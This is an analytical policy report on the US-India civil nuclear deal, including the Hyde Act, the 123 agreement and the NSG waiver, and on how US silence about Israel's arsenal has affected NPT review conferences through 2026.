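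Before using these powers, the president had to determine that seven things had happened. Six corresponded to promises India made in 2005, though some of the terms were stricter. India's safeguards, for example, now had to last "in perpetuity." The seventh was a consensus decision by the NSG to allow the trade, so Congress made American sales depend on the consent of every other supplier in the group.

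Congress also added limits that India disliked. American firms may sell India technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production only for a multinational plant in an IAEA-approved program, or for a joint project on a fuel cycle that is hard to misuse. Exports stop if an Indian company or person makes a significant transfer in breach of NSG or missile-control guidelines, unless the president finds that stopping would do more harm. The president must report every year on India's compliance and estimate how fast it is making fissile material and nuclear explosives.

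The Senate had wanted to make Indian help against Iran's nuclear program a condition, but the final act only required the president to report on it.

In his signing statement, Bush said he would treat the act's policy goals as advisory. One of those goals was to keep other countries from supplying India if the United States stopped doing so.

### An agreement without the word "test"

American and Indian negotiators finished the 123 agreement on July 27, 2007, after more than a year of argument. The agreement, as published in the U.S. State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), lasts forty years and gives India several things that most other partners lack. Boese, in *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*, judged that the text "tilts more to India's initial negotiating positions" than to the American ones.

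The US-India agreement gives India advance consent to reprocess fuel of American origin, which the United States had previously granted only to Japan and to Euratom, the European atomic energy community. India must reprocess the fuel in a new plant under IAEA safeguards, and the two governments agreed on the procedures in 2010. In Article 2, they also promise that the agreement will not affect either side's unsafeguarded nuclear activities, which in India's case means the weapons program.

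India also wanted protection against a repeat of Tarapur, where American fuel deliveries stopped after 1980 under the 1978 nonproliferation law. Article 5 commits the United States to support an Indian fuel reserve big enough to cover disruptions "over the lifetime of India's reactors." If supplies fail anyway, Washington will convene friendly countries such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom to restore them. The article makes no exception for a disruption caused by an Indian nuclear test.

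This is hard to reconcile with the Hyde Act, under which any reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements." The State Department tried to do so in written answers to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2008. It said the assurances covered only disruptions that were not India's fault and would lapse if the United States ended the agreement over a nuclear test. The administration asked the committee not to make the answers public. The committee's chairman, Howard Berman, released them on September 2, two days before the suppliers met in Vienna, and Singh's opponents accused him of misleading the country.

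American agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states normally provide that cooperation ends if the partner tests a nuclear device, but the termination article in the agreement with India does not contain the word "test." Either government can end the agreement on a year's notice, for any reason, and can stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail. The two governments must first consider whether the problem arose from a "changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. India could use that passage to argue that a Chinese or Pakistani test had forced it to respond.

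The United States has the right to demand its equipment and fuel back, as section 123 requires, but it must consult first and pay fair market value. Dismantling a power reactor and buying it back would be an extraordinary step, and the right is probably more useful as a threat.

### The safeguards agreement

The 123 agreement needed no vote in the Indian parliament, but Singh's coalition depended on Communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal. For months they would not let the government begin talks with the IAEA. The talks began in November 2007, after the government promised to show these parties the resulting draft. On July 9, 2008, the government asked the agency to circulate the draft without having shown it to them, and they withdrew their support.

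Singh won a vote of confidence on July 22 by 275 to 256. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, there were allegations of bribery, and six lawmakers came out of jail to vote. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the agreement by consensus on August 1, despite strong reservations from Pakistan and a few others.

India's safeguards agreement is item-specific, like those the IAEA uses for the other two holdouts, but India does not need a new agreement for each plant. Instead, it adds facilities to a single list when it chooses. The list was empty when the board voted, as Pakistan complained, though India had sent members a copy of its separation plan a week earlier.

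Critics worried most about a phrase in the preamble that allows India to take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops. India has never defined these measures. The head of its Atomic Energy Commission called them "unspecified sovereign actions," and he and other officials stressed that permanent safeguards were tied to permanent supplies. If India could withdraw a reactor from safeguards whenever its fuel ran short, the promise of permanent safeguards would mean little.

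The IAEA read the text differently. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, held that the specific clauses on termination override the preamble, so a plant leaves safeguards only when India and the agency jointly determine that it no longer matters for safeguards purposes. That is the more natural reading, but India and the IAEA never announced a common position.

India's Additional Protocol, which the board approved in March 2009, leaves out most of the agency's standard text and requires India only to report on its nuclear exports.

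### August and September in Vienna

The United States first showed the NSG a draft waiver in March 2006. It allowed a government to sell to India if satisfied that India "continues to fully meet all" of its commitments. Washington then revised the draft in consultation with India. The new version, submitted in August 2008, dropped that condition and kept only a promise to stay in contact, which made it weaker than the text skeptics had seen in 2006.

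They rejected it at a special meeting on August 21 and 22. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland made a joint opening statement, which Varadarajan (2008) published as *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*. Several governments, Canada and Japan reportedly among them, backed changes, and the proposed amendments numbered more than fifty on the first day. The main ones would have:

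- ended trade if India tested again;
- banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India;
- required India to conclude an Additional Protocol;
- set up a regular review of India's behavior.

Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, told reporters that India could not accept "prescriptive conditionalities." The meeting ended with a one-sentence statement that members had "exchanged views in a constructive manner."

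The group met again on September 4. More than a dozen countries were still opposed at first, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US-India nuclear agreement approved by 45-nation group*. Srivastava counts seven holdouts by the end of that day.

On September 5 Mukherjee issued a public statement in New Delhi, saying, "We remain committed to a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" (*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, 2008). He also repeated India's policy of not using nuclear weapons first and its promise not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in the statement. A day earlier, a spokesperson for India's ruling party had said that if the national interest required it, "we are ready to test not once, not twice but a hundred times."

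Even so, the statement helped win over the objectors. Austria called India's promises "decisive," and a European diplomat cited in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) described their circulation as the turning point. The objectors had wanted a binding condition and could not get one, but a new public pledge that the waiver could mention gave them something to show at home.

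India was not a member and did not attend the talks, but it had a large say in the wording. Small committees drafted language, and the American delegation passed it to the Indians, who accepted, changed or refused it. India approved a final version shortly before 11:30 that night, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand still objected. China's delegation raised no specific complaint but wanted time to consult Beijing.

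The Americans and Indians worked on the four holdouts separately because they knew that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing," as a senior Indian official told Varadarajan. Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign governments, and Bush reportedly called China's president, Hu Jintao. The Indian official recalled that China agreed first and New Zealand last. According to Srivastava, New Zealand accepted the text earlier, which would leave Austria and Ireland as the last public objectors. The group adopted the waiver by consensus on September 6.

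Some members resented it. A European diplomat told Varadarajan that several governments had been "leaned on at the highest levels." According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, another diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence."

The reluctant governments did obtain assurances that no supplier intended at the time to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that suppliers would consider India's compliance before approving a sale. These governments recorded both assurances in their national statements, which are in the group's internal records but not in the waiver.

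### Reading the waiver

The IAEA circulated the decision later that month as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008). The decision has five paragraphs. The first states the group's aims and notes India's energy needs, and the fifth covers only the text's circulation through the IAEA. The fourth asks the NSG's chair to consult India when the group changes its guidelines. An earlier draft had offered India "participation" in those decisions, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports, but members would agree only to consultation.

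The second paragraph takes note of steps that India has "voluntarily taken." They largely repeat the 2005 list:

- separating civilian facilities and declaring them to the IAEA;
- negotiating the safeguards agreement;
- committing to an Additional Protocol;
- refraining from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- setting up national export controls;
- adhering to the NSG's guidelines;
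- continuing the testing moratorium, and being ready to work toward a treaty on fissile material.

The third paragraph grants the exemption. It sets aside paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the guidelines for reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear goods. Paragraph 4(a) requires full-scope safeguards, and paragraphs 4(b) and 4(c) contain the old exceptions to that requirement, which India no longer needs. The waiver also sets aside two paragraphs of the separate guidelines for dual-use goods.

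Nuclear Suppliers Group members "may" now sell to India for use in safeguarded civil facilities, but they do not have to. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) noted that Australia and Japan still had national policies against such sales. All the other guidelines still apply. Under paragraphs 6 and 7, which the waiver mentions by number, suppliers should "exercise restraint" with enrichment and reprocessing technology but are not forbidden to sell it.

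The extent to which India is bound by its promises depends on the opening words of the third paragraph. The group adopts the new policy "based on the commitments and actions mentioned above," as India reiterated them on September 5, and "without prejudice to national positions thereon." The skeptics won the first phrase, which allows them to argue that the exemption lasts only as long as India keeps its commitments.

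The second phrase weakens that argument. According to Varadarajan, Argentina and Brazil asked for it because both wanted to enrich uranium themselves and did not want to endorse the idea that withholding such technology is a nonproliferation measure. Indian officials were pleased because the phrase weakens the link between India's promises and the suppliers' permission. Each government can hold its own view of what India promised and what follows if India breaks its word.

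The waiver also requires members to tell one another at each annual meeting which nuclear transfers to India they have approved. If any member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations," all members will meet and then act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines.

### Congress approves in a hurry

Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on September 10 with his determination that India had met all seven of the Hyde Act's conditions. One condition required India to have filed a declaration of its civilian facilities, but an IAEA spokesperson said on September 18 that it had "not yet" done so. The State Department answered that the copy of the separation plan India had sent to the agency in July satisfied the act, although it was not the formal declaration the safeguards agreement called for.

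The Hyde Act also required Congress to wait for thirty days of continuous session, but the session was due to end sooner, so Congress passed a new law that skipped the wait. Berman, who had complained of ambiguities in the agreement, agreed to support the bill after Rice promised to make a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the NPT her "highest priority" at the NSG. The House approved the agreement by 298 to 117 on September 27 and the Senate by 86 to 13 on October 1. The agreement entered into force on December 6, 2008.

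The new law kept the agreement subject to the Hyde Act and the Atomic Energy Act. It also recorded that the United States understands the agreement as the administration had explained it to Congress. This made the State Department's answers on fuel supplies the official American interpretation, but India did not agree to it.

### If India tests again

The American and international documents treat a future test quite differently.

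| | Does it mention a future test? | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hyde Act and Atomic Energy Act | Yes | American exports stop unless the president overrides the cutoff, and Congress can block the override |
| 123 agreement | No | Washington can end the agreement after consultations |
| NSG waiver | No, though it lists the current moratorium | Any member can call a meeting, but the group can cut off trade only by consensus |

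Section 106 of the Hyde Act ends the waivers if the president determines that India has exploded a nuclear device after December 18, 2006. The old export bans would then return, along with section 129's separate ban on any non-nuclear-weapon state that tests. The president could override section 129 only after waiting at least sixty days, during which Congress could vote to block the override.

Senators Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman wanted the 2008 law to state plainly that nuclear trade would end if India tested a nuclear weapon. The bill's managers called their amendment unnecessary. One of them, Richard Lugar, said, "If India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over." The Senate rejected the amendment.

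The NSG waiver addresses nuclear testing only indirectly. It lists India's testing moratorium among the commitments on which the exemption rests. A test would presumably require consultations, and members would then turn to paragraph 16 of the group's guidelines, which mentions "an explosion of a nuclear device" and lets them agree to stop all nuclear supplies. The NSG decides by consensus, which made the waiver hard to obtain and makes it even harder to revoke, because a single friendly government could keep the exemption in place.

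New Zealand announced on September 6 that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India conducted a nuclear test. Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), issued the same day, called the result a "clean waiver." Lewis (2008), an arms control scholar, wrote that one side had to be wrong and that he did not want to find out which.

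India has the better case on the wording alone, because nothing in the waiver makes it lapse. New Zealand's reading could still prove right politically, since any supplier can stop its own sales without asking the group, and many probably would after a test.

If the United States stops nuclear exports to India, other suppliers might continue, and American companies would lose business to them. Berman had warned Rice of this in August, and Squassoni made the same point after the vote. Congress responded by restating in the 2008 law that if American exports stop, US policy is to seek to prevent other countries from replacing them. That may be hard to do, because in December 2009 Russia initialed an agreement with India under which fuel deliveries continue even if the agreement ends.

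Srivastava explains that India insisted on this freedom to test because it had tried its newer weapon designs only once, in 1998, and wanted to be able to check them if China, Pakistan or the United States resumed testing, not because it planned to test soon. If India then tested, it was prepared to explain why and let its suppliers decide whether to continue supplying it.

### What India kept

India did not join the NPT, agree to full-scope safeguards, or accept any limit on the number of its weapons. Singh assured parliament in July 2005 that nothing in the joint statement would restrict the weapons program, and no later document restricted it. Burns, who led the negotiations for the United States, said in 2007 that "what India does on the strategic side is India's business."

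India also did not stop making fissile material for weapons. The UN Security Council had called on India and Pakistan to stop in 1998, and the Hyde Act made a moratorium by India, Pakistan and China an American goal. India agreed only to help negotiate a treaty banning production, and those talks had been stuck for years. Until there is a treaty, India can produce as much plutonium for weapons as its unsafeguarded reactors allow, while imported fuel supplies its civilian reactors.

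India also accepted no legal ban on testing. It has not signed the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and it can end its voluntary moratorium. Mukherjee told India's Parliament that the country has "the sovereign right to test" and would use it if the national interest required. He added that the self-declared moratorium was the only restraint.

### Why India is still not a recognized nuclear-weapon state

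The NPT's 1967 cutoff excludes India from nuclear-weapon-state status, and neither Congress nor the NSG can change that date. India needed a waiver to buy foreign reactors, which China does not, because American law and the suppliers still count India as a non-nuclear-weapon state under that cutoff.

India's safeguards also differ from those of the five recognized powers, which can withdraw civilian plants they have offered for safeguards. India had hoped for similar freedom to move plants between its civilian and military lists, according to the Arms Control Association's 2005 account. But under the agreement India signed, a plant stays on the IAEA's list unless the agency agrees to remove it.

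India got some of the language of equal status. In the 2005 statement, Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should have the same benefits as other such states. The 123 agreement uses similar terms for both countries. This wording let Singh claim at home that India had parity with the United States, and it let American officials deny that they had recognized a sixth nuclear-weapon state.

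Mukherjee's statement of September 5 includes a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which only a country that has them can make. Varadarajan argues that by referring to this statement, the NSG acknowledged "the reality if not the legitimacy" of India's arsenal, though the group may not have meant to. India still counted as a state outside the NPT. In June 2011 the NSG agreed that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must belong to the treaty, which excludes India.

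## What did the silence about Israel cost the nonproliferation rules, and what did it protect?

Most of the evidence about how U.S. silence on Israel harmed the nonproliferation rules comes from the NPT's review conferences, because the United States never changed a rule for Israel and so left no old and new versions of a statute to compare. The treaty's members hold these conferences roughly every five years. Israel is not a member and does not take part, but delegates have argued about its nuclear program at most of them since 1995.

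Other governments object to Israel's weapons, to American protection of Israel, and to the refusal of both countries to admit that the weapons exist. An Israeli declaration would end only the refusal, so each dispute raises the question of whether a declaration would have prevented it or whether the arsenal itself caused it.

### The price of extending the treaty

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its parties would decide whether to extend it. They met in New York in the spring of 1995 to make that decision. According to the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), 175 delegations took part, and Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely had 111 sponsors. The supporters had enough votes to win but presumably did not want to make the treaty permanent over the open opposition of dozens of members.

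That gave the Arab states some leverage. The conference added a resolution on the Middle East because 14 of them insisted on it, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the resolution. On May 11 the conference adopted the extension and then the resolution, both without a vote. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, the parties had to address the Middle East to avoid a vote on the extension.

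In the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995), the parties noted with concern that the region still had "unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." They called on every state there, "without exception," to join the NPT and accept full-scope safeguards. They also endorsed a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and called on all parties, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to "exert their utmost efforts" to help establish it.

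The resolution did not name Israel. Jordan's delegate told the conference that his country would have liked a clear call on Israel to join the treaty. Syria's delegate refused to agree to either text while Israel stayed outside the treaty, and said "everyone knows that Israel does have an arsenal of nuclear weapons."

Leaving out Israel's name did little lasting harm. At their next conference, in 2000, the parties named Israel and stressed the importance of its joining the NPT and accepting safeguards. The United States could accept this without breaking its silence, because asking a country to join the treaty does not require anyone to say whether it has built nuclear weapons.

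The promise of "utmost efforts" caused more trouble. Since 1969 the United States had declined to press Israel to sign the NPT, and now it had publicly promised to work for a zone that Israel could join only by giving up its weapons. It is hard to see how it could have kept both commitments. The Arab states had also given up their best leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty with no expiry date. They still hold that the resolution was why they agreed, according to *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts Resolution on the Middle East*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

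### A conference that never met

The 2005 review conference ended without an agreed document, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. In 2010 the parties agreed on one, partly by turning the 1995 resolution's promise into a plan with a date. In the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010), they regretted that "little progress" had followed the resolution and asked the UN secretary-general and the resolution's three sponsors to convene a conference on the zone in 2012, "to be attended by all States of the Middle East."

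The same paragraph required "arrangements freely arrived at by the States of the region," which in practice let Israel, or any other state there, delay the meeting. The organizers chose a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, to prepare it and planned to hold it in Helsinki in December 2012. On November 23 they postponed it without setting a new date. The United States attributed the postponement to conditions in the Middle East and disagreements over "core issues."

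*Egypt Protests Inaction on WMD Meeting* (Taylor and Davenport, 2013) reports that by then every country in the region except Israel had said it would attend the conference. Some observers suspected that Iran had accepted only after learning of the postponement. A former member of Israel's parliament told Taylor and Davenport that Israel wanted "core regional security issues" on the agenda. He complained that the Arab League would let Israel into the preparatory talks only if Israel first promised to attend the conference.

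Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva on April 29, 2013. Its leader, Hisham Badr, denounced the "unacceptable and continuous failure" to schedule the conference and demanded an exact date. An Egyptian official warned that more Arab League members might boycott the next year's meeting. The walkout did little harm to the treaty, since Egypt remained a member and was negotiating at the 2015 review conference. But Egypt, which had helped secure the treaty's extension, was now using NPT meetings to protest that it had not received what it was due in return.

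Israel's opacity probably made the argument over the agenda worse, because a government that will not admit having nuclear weapons can hardly discuss the terms for giving them up. Even if Israel had declared its arsenal, it would have had no obvious reason to disarm while it regarded several of the other participants as threats.

### The collapse of 2015

The 2015 review conference was the clearest case of the accommodation of Israel harming the NPT's members. The draft final document would have had the secretary-general convene the zone conference by March 1, 2016. The states of the region were to agree on an agenda by consensus. But according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015), the text also seemed to let the conference go ahead without an agreement.

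On the last day, May 22, the United States rejected that part of the draft, with support from the United Kingdom and Canada, and Netanyahu thanked it for doing so. In *Remarks at the 2015 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review Conference*, Gottemoeller (2015), the senior American arms control official, objected to "an arbitrary deadline" and to a process that lacked the consent of all the region's states. She said the United States had been ready to accept the rest of the document. An Egyptian official replied the next day that "without deadlines, no progress will be made," according to the Arms Control Association's *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting*.

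Gottemoeller's procedural point was reasonable, since a zone would be worth little if its most important member had never agreed to discuss it. The Egyptian official was also right that waiting for Israel's consent could delay the process indefinitely. The talks had already missed their 2012 date by more than two years, although Israeli and Arab diplomats had met in person at Glion, in Switzerland.

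Iran's delegate spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. The delegate was surprised that two of the treaty's official custodians would waste the opportunity "simply to protect a single non-signatory," in the words of the summary in the United Nations' *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden* (2015). Egypt's delegate said it was a sad day for the NPT and for the resolution that had underpinned the treaty's extension.

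The document the parties failed to agree on was modest. CNS reports that many states without nuclear weapons thought its disarmament section was weak, although none seemed ready to block the document for that reason. The bigger loss may have been the 2010 plan. According to SIPRI, the United States said the plan's mandate had expired because the parties had not agreed on a new document.

*US rejects nuclear disarmament document over Israel concerns*, a news report carried by Amwal Al Ghad, noted that a zone conference "might force Israel to acknowledge" its program. This is the most direct link between the failure and the silence, but probably a minor one. An openly nuclear Israel would also have resisted a deadline for talks about its disarmament, and Washington would very likely have supported Israel.

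### The zone conference without Israel

Supporters of the zone were blocked at the NPT, so they turned to the UN General Assembly, where the United States has no veto. In 2018 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to hold a week-long conference every year until the participants had drafted a treaty establishing the zone. The first session met in 2019. Israel has not attended any session, and the United States is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that has never observed one.

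UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference* records that 22 of the 24 members attended the November 2025 session on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Participants, including Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia, discussed how a future treaty would settle disputes and what guarantees the nuclear powers should give. In the United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025), they said that Israel's refusal to join the NPT and accept full-scope safeguards "undermined the credibility of the non-proliferation regime" and put extra burdens on states in the region that were behaving well. The Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026) reported that Oman chaired the seventh session in New York in November 2026.

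Egypt uses the IAEA in the same way. In September 2026 the agency's General Conference adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

None of this has opened Dimona to inspectors, but it keeps Arab governments' complaint inside institutions that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. There, they ask for the rules to be applied to Israel rather than asking to be released from them. They want Israel to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and accept inspections, and a declaration that it has nuclear weapons would not bring about either.

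### Failures with other causes

The NPT's last three review conferences ended without an agreed document, and only the first failed mainly over the Middle East zone.

| Review conference | Main dispute | Who objected | Connection with Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A deadline for a conference on a Middle East zone | The United States, supported by the United Kingdom and Canada | Direct |
| 2022 | References to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia had occupied | Russia | None |
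| 2026 | A sentence about Iran, and the omission of US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites | The United States and Iran disagreed, and the president did not put the text forward | Through the war with Iran |

The final draft in 2026 said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, withheld the text, so neither side had to block it formally. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that the paragraph on Iran was the only one still in brackets, which mark unsettled wording.

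Other disputes might have blocked the document anyway. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea, and the argument over Zaporizhzhia was unsettled. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) puts much of the blame on the five nuclear-weapon states, which removed every commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

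Later drafts also had less to say about the 1995 resolution. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that early versions called on the region's non-members to join the NPT without delay, but the last one barely mentioned Israel. Rauf, a former IAEA official, says the United States had resisted language obliging Israel to accept full-scope safeguards. The Arab states complained about this in their closing statement, but it was not what stopped the conference.

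### The war with Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and on February 28, 2026, began a wider war that was still going on in early November. Rauf reports that the attacks caused the IAEA to lose track of nuclear material in Iran. By the time of the review conference, Iran had not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

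Iran had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. Israel, a nuclear-armed country that had done neither, then attacked it. At the end of the review conference, Iran's delegate complained that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked his country. The American delegate replied that Iran was "a prolific Treaty violator," according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The reply has some legal force, because Iran has obligations under the treaty and Israel has none. But other governments may conclude from the war that joining the treaty brings inspections without protection.

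The war would have raised that problem even if Israel had declared its arsenal years earlier. An Israeli attack also doesn't have to wreck a review conference. Chatham House points out that the 1985 conference reached consensus although Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq a few years before. The United States and the Soviet Union were then working together to get an agreement.

The silence caused a narrower difficulty for Washington, which was demanding a sentence about weapons that Iran must never have while its officials would not discuss the ones Israel already had. Castro raised another concern, telling CNN that it is dangerous for the United States to fight beside Israel without knowing its "red line" for nuclear use. The two governments could discuss this privately without breaking their public silence, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Members of Congress, who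 have to judge the risks of the war, can ask about Israel's weapons in open hearings, but under the policy officials do not confirm the arsenal.

### What Egypt has held back

Egypt has refused to take on several obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. It has no Additional Protocol with the IAEA and has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention or ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Rauf lists Egypt, Israel and Iran among nine states that must still ratify the test ban treaty before it can take effect.

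These refusals weaken the nonproliferation rules. The refusal of the Additional Protocol is probably the most important, because the protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. It is less clear how much Israel is to blame. Egyptian officials have long linked their position to Israel's, but a government that disliked intrusive inspections, or wanted to keep a chemical option, would have good reason to give the same explanation. Their sincerity would be tested only if Israel joined the treaties.

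Whatever Egypt's motives, an Israeli declaration would not meet Egypt's stated conditions. It might even lead Egypt to make them stricter, since an Egyptian government would find it harder to accept new inspections just after its neighbor had announced a nuclear arsenal.

### How Iran and Saudi Arabia use the argument

Iranian diplomats have cited Israel's arsenal at NPT meetings for more than thirty years. In 1995 Iran's delegate said the "Israeli nuclear threat must be checked" and that Israel "should be compelled" to join the treaty. Iran says it does not want nuclear weapons, so it cannot openly use Israel's arsenal to justify building its own. Instead, it cites the arsenal to argue that the United States applies the rules selectively. That argument has won sympathy from governments that distrust Iran, as in 2015, when Iran spoke for the whole Non-Aligned Movement.

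Saudi Arabia took part in the 2025 conference that criticized Israel, but the arsenal it worries about is one that Iran does not yet have. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that his government would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran obtained one. He has made no such threat in response to Israel's weapons, although Israel had the bomb before he was born. This is some of the best evidence that Israel's weapons have not been driving Saudi policy. It does not show whether the silence about them is the reason, since Saudi Arabia may see Iran as the more dangerous neighbor.

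That threat is relevant to the proposed nuclear trade agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), the agreement would limit IAEA inspections to sites that Saudi Arabia declares. It also provides for a joint study of building an enrichment plant in the kingdom, and a further study could lead to enriching uranium to 20 percent, which takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

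Four House Democrats introduced a resolution against the agreement in September, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote. CNN reported on November 7 that the agreement was still before Congress. Trump has also made the agreement depend on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel.

Rubio defended the deal by arguing that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia. The weak inspection terms therefore seem to result more from commercial rivalry and Washington's regional diplomacy than from anything about Dimona. If Saudi Arabia accepts Trump's condition, it will establish relations with a nuclear-armed Israel in return for reactors. That is probably easier for an Arab government while Israel does not advertise its weapons.

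### What the silence protected

Defenders of the silence can point out that Israel has had nuclear weapons for nearly sixty years and is still the only country in the Middle East with them. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, as Egyptian Streets' *Egypt, U.S. clash over nuclear free Middle East at the United Nations* (2015) notes, long after its government had reason to believe that Israel had the bomb. Algeria joined a few months before the 1995 conference. According to Rauf, Israel is now the only state in the region outside the treaty. The others have all formally given up nuclear weapons, even though most of them believe Israel has a weapons program at Dimona.

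The silence may have made it easier for Arab governments to join the NPT by sparing them a public challenge. If an Israeli prime minister had announced the arsenal in 1970, Egypt's leaders would have had to tell their own people how they would respond. They could have started a weapons program, sought a Soviet guarantee or openly accepted the situation, but each choice would have been expensive or humiliating. Because neither Israel nor the United States confirmed the arsenal, Egypt's leaders could postpone the decision and later join the NPT without seeming to submit. American officials reasoned similarly in 1975 when they chose to be vague about Israel's weapons.

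The conduct of Arab governments since then fits this account. In 1995 Syria's delegate told other diplomats that everyone knew about the weapons, yet Syria remained in the NPT. Open statements by Israeli officials have drawn a sharper response. The 2025 zone conference "unequivocally condemned" statements from 2023 that it regarded as nuclear threats against Gaza and Iran, and asked the Security Council to act. But an explicit threat is worse than an announcement, so the comparison does not settle how neighbors would react to a calm declaration.

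The silence did not stop every neighbor from seeking a bomb. Iraq and Libya both ran secret nuclear weapons programs while members of the NPT. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. War, sanctions and inspections then ended Iraq's program, and Libya gave up its own under foreign pressure. Egypt had stronger reasons than Israeli discretion to stay non-nuclear, including its 1979 peace treaty with Israel and the American aid that came with it, both of which a bomb program would have put at risk.

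For these reasons, it is impossible to say how much the silence contributed. Nearly every state in the region belonged to the NPT while Israel maintained its opacity, and that opacity probably helped Egypt. Whether it also prevented a nuclear cascade is uncertain, because nobody knows how many Arab governments would have sought the bomb if Israel had declared its own.

### Would a declaration help?

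Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement "may increase pressures on other countries in the region to follow suit" and could lead to a runaway arms race. Neighboring governments would learn nothing new about Israel's capabilities, so the pressure would have to come from their publics, their rivals and their own past statements. Before seeking nuclear weapons, Saudi Arabia and Egypt would still have to weigh the loss of American cooperation and the danger of an Israeli attack. Kroenig is probably right that the pressure would rise, but it is much less certain that a government would act on it.

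Avner Cohen, the historian of the 1969 understanding, and Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that opacity had served Israel well but had become a burden. They said it made Israel look as though it had something shameful to hide, kept it from presenting itself as a responsible nuclear power, and was hard to reconcile with democratic debate at home. They argued that acknowledging its weapons would let Israel take part openly in arms control.

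Their point about arms control is the most relevant to the NPT. If Israel admitted having nuclear weapons, it could much more easily discuss a limit on its plutonium production or a promise about when it would use the weapons. American officials could also answer questions about Israel instead of referring them to a government that will not reply. But these gains depend on what Israel would offer along with the admission. An admission alone would leave Dimona closed to inspectors and the 1995 resolution unfulfilled, and it would remove the vagueness that Arab governments have found useful.

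The timing is also worse now than in 2010. In the middle of a war with Iran, many people would take a declaration as a threat, whatever Israel intended, and Iran could cite it to justify leaving the NPT. Israel could not take back a declaration that went badly, and it can still end its silence at any time.

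## What did India's exemption cost the nonproliferation rules, and what did it gain?

Supporters and critics of India's exemption made public predictions, mostly between 2005 and 2008, that can be checked against what happened. The critics were mostly right about Pakistan and China but mostly wrong about other countries. The supporters were right that India would keep its promises, though it would probably have kept several of them without a deal. They badly overestimated how many American reactors India would buy.

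### What each side predicted

The critics had settled on their main objections by about 2006. The Belfer Center's *The India-US Nuclear Deal*, a set of slides by one of the scientists who studied India's plutonium supply, lists four. The deal would:

- undermine the NPT;
- leave India with a large capacity to make weapons plutonium outside safeguards;
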